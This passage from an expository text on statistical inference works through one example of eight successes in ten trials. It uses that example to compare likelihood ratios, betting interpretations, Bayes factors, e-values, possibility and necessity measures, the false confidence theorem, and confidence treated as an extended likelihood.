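The limit also holds for an investigator who checks the ratio after every trial and stops as soon as it reaches 8. Each success multiplies the ratio by 1.6 and each failure by 0.4. Within ten trials, the investigator can stop after five successes in a row or after seven successes and one failure, and the probability of stopping is 0.051 if p is 0.5. With no limit on the number of trials, the probability rises to about 0.09. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. The stopping plan affects how often a ratio of 8 arises when p is 0.5, but no plan can raise the probability above 0.125.

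The numbers 1.6 and 0.4 can also be read as multipliers in a bet. A gambler stakes everything on each trial, and each success multiplies the stake by 1.6 while each failure multiplies it by 0.4. If p is 0.5, the average multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair. Eight successes and two failures multiply the initial stake by the likelihood ratio, 6.87, so £1 becomes £6.87. Large winnings are a reason to doubt that p is 0.5, because they are rare in a fair game.

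This gives some reason to prefer the likelihood ratio to its square, which Fisher's argument about information could not do. The square would multiply the stake by 2.56 or 0.16 on each trial, and a gambler would turn £1 into about £22 on average over ten trials even if p were 0.5. The likelihood ratio can be interpreted as winnings in a fair game without any prior, although winnings are not a degree of belief.

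### Rivals chosen after the data

The limit of 1/k holds only if the rival hypothesis is named before the trials. After any ten trials, someone can propose that those exact successes and failures were bound to occur in that order. The data have a probability of 1 under this hypothesis. Its likelihood is therefore 1,024 times that of p = 0.5 and, if eight of the trials were successes, 149 times that of p = 0.8, the best-fitting chance of success.

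A follower of Royall can reply that the data do support this hypothesis over p = 0.5 by 1,024 to 1, and that we disbelieve it because it was so implausible to begin with. The reply is consistent, and prior probabilities explain it. There is one such hypothesis for each of the 1,024 possible sequences. Suppose someone gives these hypotheses a total prior probability of one-half, spread evenly, and gives p = 0.5 the other half. Whatever sequence occurs, it refutes all but one of the 1,024. The remaining one has a posterior probability of exactly one-half, so the odds between "the outcome was bound to happen" and "the coin is fair" have not changed.

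But the reply makes the law of likelihood much less useful by itself. When every possible sample counts as evidence of 1,024 to 1 against a true hypothesis, investigators can learn little from the law until they add a prior or a rule about which rivals to consider.

Composite hypotheses raise a milder form of the same problem, because someone has to decide how to combine their members. Neyman and Pearson used the member that fit the data best. A Bayesian averages the members' likelihoods, weighted by a prior, and the ratio of two such averages is a Bayes factor. The table compares p = 0.5 with several rival hypotheses after eight successes in ten trials. Its last column gives the average of each ratio over all possible results if p is 0.5.

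| Rival to p = 0.5 | Ratio in favour of the rival | Average ratio if p is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.8, named in advance | 6.9 | 1 |
| p above 0.5, evenly averaged | 4.0 | 1 |
| Any p, evenly averaged | 2.1 | 1 |
| p above 0.5, best-fitting value | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| Any p, best-fitting value | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| This exact sequence was bound to occur | 1,024 | 1,024 |

An average above 1 means that the gambler would profit from a true hypothesis, so the ratio exaggerates the evidence. In the ten trials the exaggeration is often slight. The ratio for the best-fitting p reaches 1,024 only after ten successes or ten failures, which has a probability of 0.002, twice the limit of 1/k. But in the 1928 example of two observations, chance alone produced a ratio of 14,000 about once in 180 pairs, far more often than 1/k allows. And if someone keeps tossing a fair coin, the ratio for the best-fitting p is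 certain to pass any value they choose eventually.

The averages keep the guarantee, but they can favour a hypothesis more than something it implies. The second hypothesis in the table, that p is above 0.5, implies the third, that p is not 0.5. Yet the data favour the second over p = 0.5 by a factor of 4.0 and the third by only 2.1. A person cannot reasonably believe a claim more strongly than something it implies, so the averages cannot measure belief. This behaviour is easier to accept in a measure of support, because the even average over every p includes many values below 0.5 that predicted the data badly. Using the best-fitting member of each hypothesis avoids the problem, because adding members to a hypothesis can never lower its highest likelihood.

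### E-values

Since about 2020, many statisticians have studied e-values, which keep the property in the table's first three rows. An e-value is calculated from the data, is never negative, and has an average of at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is composite, this limit on the average must hold for every one of its members. A likelihood ratio between two simple hypotheses is an e-value, and so are the two averaged ratios in the table. The limit of 1/k holds for all e-values by the same kind of argument.

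The ratio for p = 0.8 against p = 0.5 is also an e-value against the composite hypothesis that p is at most 0.5, because the gambler's average multiplier in each trial is 0.4 + 1.2p, which never exceeds 1 for those values. The ratio of 6.9 is therefore evidence against all of those values together, and it neither requires a prior nor exaggerates the evidence.

E-values are also convenient when people decide to continue an experiment because the results look promising. Chugg and colleagues describe a trial with 50 patients that gives a tail probability of 0.1. This encourages the researchers' boss to pay for 30 more patients. The researchers can't validly pool the patients and calculate an ordinary tail probability, because the second group was added only because of the first group's results. Even if the boss changes his mind and stops, the original figure is invalid as long as he would have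 continued after some other result. The researchers can instead multiply e-values from the two groups, and the product is still an e-value.

This robustness has drawbacks. Dividing 1 by an e-value gives a valid but cautious tail probability, which for the ten trials is 0.146 instead of 0.055. The e-value also depends on how the investigator chooses to bet, and Chugg and colleagues acknowledge that there is less agreement on the best e-value than on the best test. A gambler who never bets always ends with £1, even if the hypothesis is false, so a low e-value need not be evidence for the hypothesis.

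A high e-value may not be evidence for anything in particular either. Boris Ryabko and Viktor Monarev (2005) found that ordinary compression programs could shorten the output of standard random number generators. By an argument from coding theory, saving 10 bits gives an e-value of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, against the hypothesis that the bits are independent fair coin flips. This e-value is also a likelihood ratio, which compares a complicated distribution implied by the compression program with fair coin flips. Nobody believes that the complicated distribution produced the bits. By the law of likelihood, the bits support it over fair coin flips by 1,024 to 1, but an investigator learns only that the bits are not independent fair coin flips.

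### Likelihood as a degree of possibility

Fisher compared the likelihood of "A or B" to the height of "Jackson or Johnson". One way to give "A or B" a likelihood is to use the larger of the two likelihoods, like using the taller man's height. Glenn Shafer used likelihood in this way in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), and Didier Dubois, Serafín Moral and Henri Prade (1997) used it to interpret degrees of possibility. These range from 0 to 1, as probabilities do, but the possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two possibilities, whereas the probabilities of mutually exclusive hypotheses add.

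If the highest likelihood is set at 1, as Fisher did, then p = 0.5 has a possibility of 0.146 after eight successes in ten. The hypothesis that p is at most 0.5 has the same possibility, since 0.5 is its best-fitting value. The hypothesis that p exceeds 0.5 has a possibility of 1, which means only that the data fit it perfectly well. Necessity measures how far the data rule out everything else. It is 1 minus the possibility of the opposite hypothesis, so the necessity that p exceeds 0.5 is 0.854.

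This repairs a weakness in Fisher's claim about belief. The hypothesis "either 0.7 or 0.8" now has a number, at least as high as the number for 0.8 alone. But the pair of numbers can be vague. For the hypothesis that p is between 0.7 and 0.9, the necessity is 0.23 and the possibility is 1, while a uniform prior gives a posterior probability of 0.60. The wide gap between necessity and possibility shows how much of that 0.60 comes from the prior.

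Taking the maximum does not by itself show that 0.146 is the right degree of anything, because squared likelihoods also combine by the maximum and would give p = 0.5 a possibility of 0.021 instead. *An efficient Monte Carlo method for valid prior-free possibilistic statistical inference* (2025) contains a similar objection, that possibilities taken directly from the likelihood lack justification for their "belief-forming inferential weight".

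As a remedy, the American statistician Ryan Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, uses the relative likelihood only to rank the values of a parameter. He defines the possibility of a value as the probability, if that value is true, of data that fit it no better than the observed data do. If p is 0.5, the results that fit it no better than the observed eight successes are 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 successes. Their total probability, 0.109, is the calibrated possibility of p = 0.5. Squaring the likelihoods would not change this possibility, because it leaves the ranking the same. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) points out that in many standard problems the result is the tail probability from a likelihood-ratio test, which Neyman and Pearson calculated in 1928.

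Martin adds a way to use the whole set of these numbers to describe uncertainty. If a hypothesis is true, its calibrated possibility is 0.05 or less in at most 5 per cent of samples, and a false hypothesis seldom has a high necessity. Michael Balch and colleagues proved in 2019 that ordinary probabilities calculated from data cannot guarantee this, a result they called the false confidence theorem. However these probabilities are calculated, they will give some false hypothesis a high probability in most samples.

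Suppose one observation comes from a normal population with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean that is in fact 0. The hypothesis that the mean lies outside the range from −0.01 to 0.01 is then false, but the fiducial distribution, or a Bayesian posterior from a flat prior, gives it a probability above 0.99 in every sample. Critics call such cases trivial, since the hypothesis leaves out only a tiny range. Martin replies that false confidence also affects ordinary questions, such as where a fitted line crosses zero. In his simulation of that problem, the standard Bayesian method often gave a high probability to a false answer.

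The theorem is a good reason to distrust a posterior probability that comes from a prior nobody believes, but a weaker objection when the prior represents real knowledge. Someone who draws coins from the bag will sometimes be confident and wrong about one coin, but over many draws will be right as often as the probabilities indicate. Martin assumes in his argument that the investigator knows nothing beforehand, though he says this is rare in practice.

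Calibration also means giving up the likelihood principle. Under the second-failure plan, only larger numbers of successes fit p = 0.5 as badly as eight does, so the calibrated possibility of 0.5 falls from 0.109 to 0.020. The uncalibrated 0.146 is the same under both plans but has no guaranteed error rate. *Probabilistic approximations of possibility measures and fiducial inference for discrete models* (2026) applies Martin's construction to fiducial inference from discrete data such as counts, where Fisher's argument gave only inequalities.

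### Confidence as a likelihood

Statisticians had extended likelihood to random quantities that nobody observes, and whether a confidence interval contains the true value is one such quantity. As *Statistical Inference for Random Unknowns via Modifications of Extended Likelihood* (2023) recounts, Yudi Pawitan and Youngjo Lee showed that the confidence attached to an interval, such as 95 per cent, is a likelihood in this extended sense, although Fisher had denied that an interval has a likelihood.

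Michael Lavine and Jan Bjørnstad objected in 2022 that confidence cannot be a likelihood, because it depends on how the experiment is run. In the example of the ten trials, the confidence that p exceeds 0.5 is one minus the tail probability for p = 0.5. This is 0.945 under the plan of exactly ten trials and 0.980 under the plan of stopping at the second failure, although the ordinary likelihood function has the same shape in both.

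*Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) gives a rule for updating confidence that explains the difference. To add new data, an investigator multiplies the earlier confidence by the new likelihood, just as a Bayesian multiplies a prior. Dividing the confidence by the likelihood of all the data therefore gives an implied prior. For the ten trials, this prior is proportional to 1/p under the first plan and to 1/(p(1 − p)) under the second, so confidence depends on the plan as well as on the likelihood of the observed data.

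Lee has also suggested that confidence, unlike probability, can reach 1 for a universal law after enough observations without an exception. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) rejects this as a solution to the problem of induction. Ten successes in ten trials illustrate a reason for caution. The universal law is that p, the probability of success, is exactly 1. If the tail probability includes the observed result, the confidence that p is below any value m is m¹⁰, which leaves no confidence for p = 1. If it includes only more extreme results, of which there are none, p = 1 gets a confidence of 1. The ten successes are the same evidence either way, so neither figure can be a reason to accept or dismiss the law.
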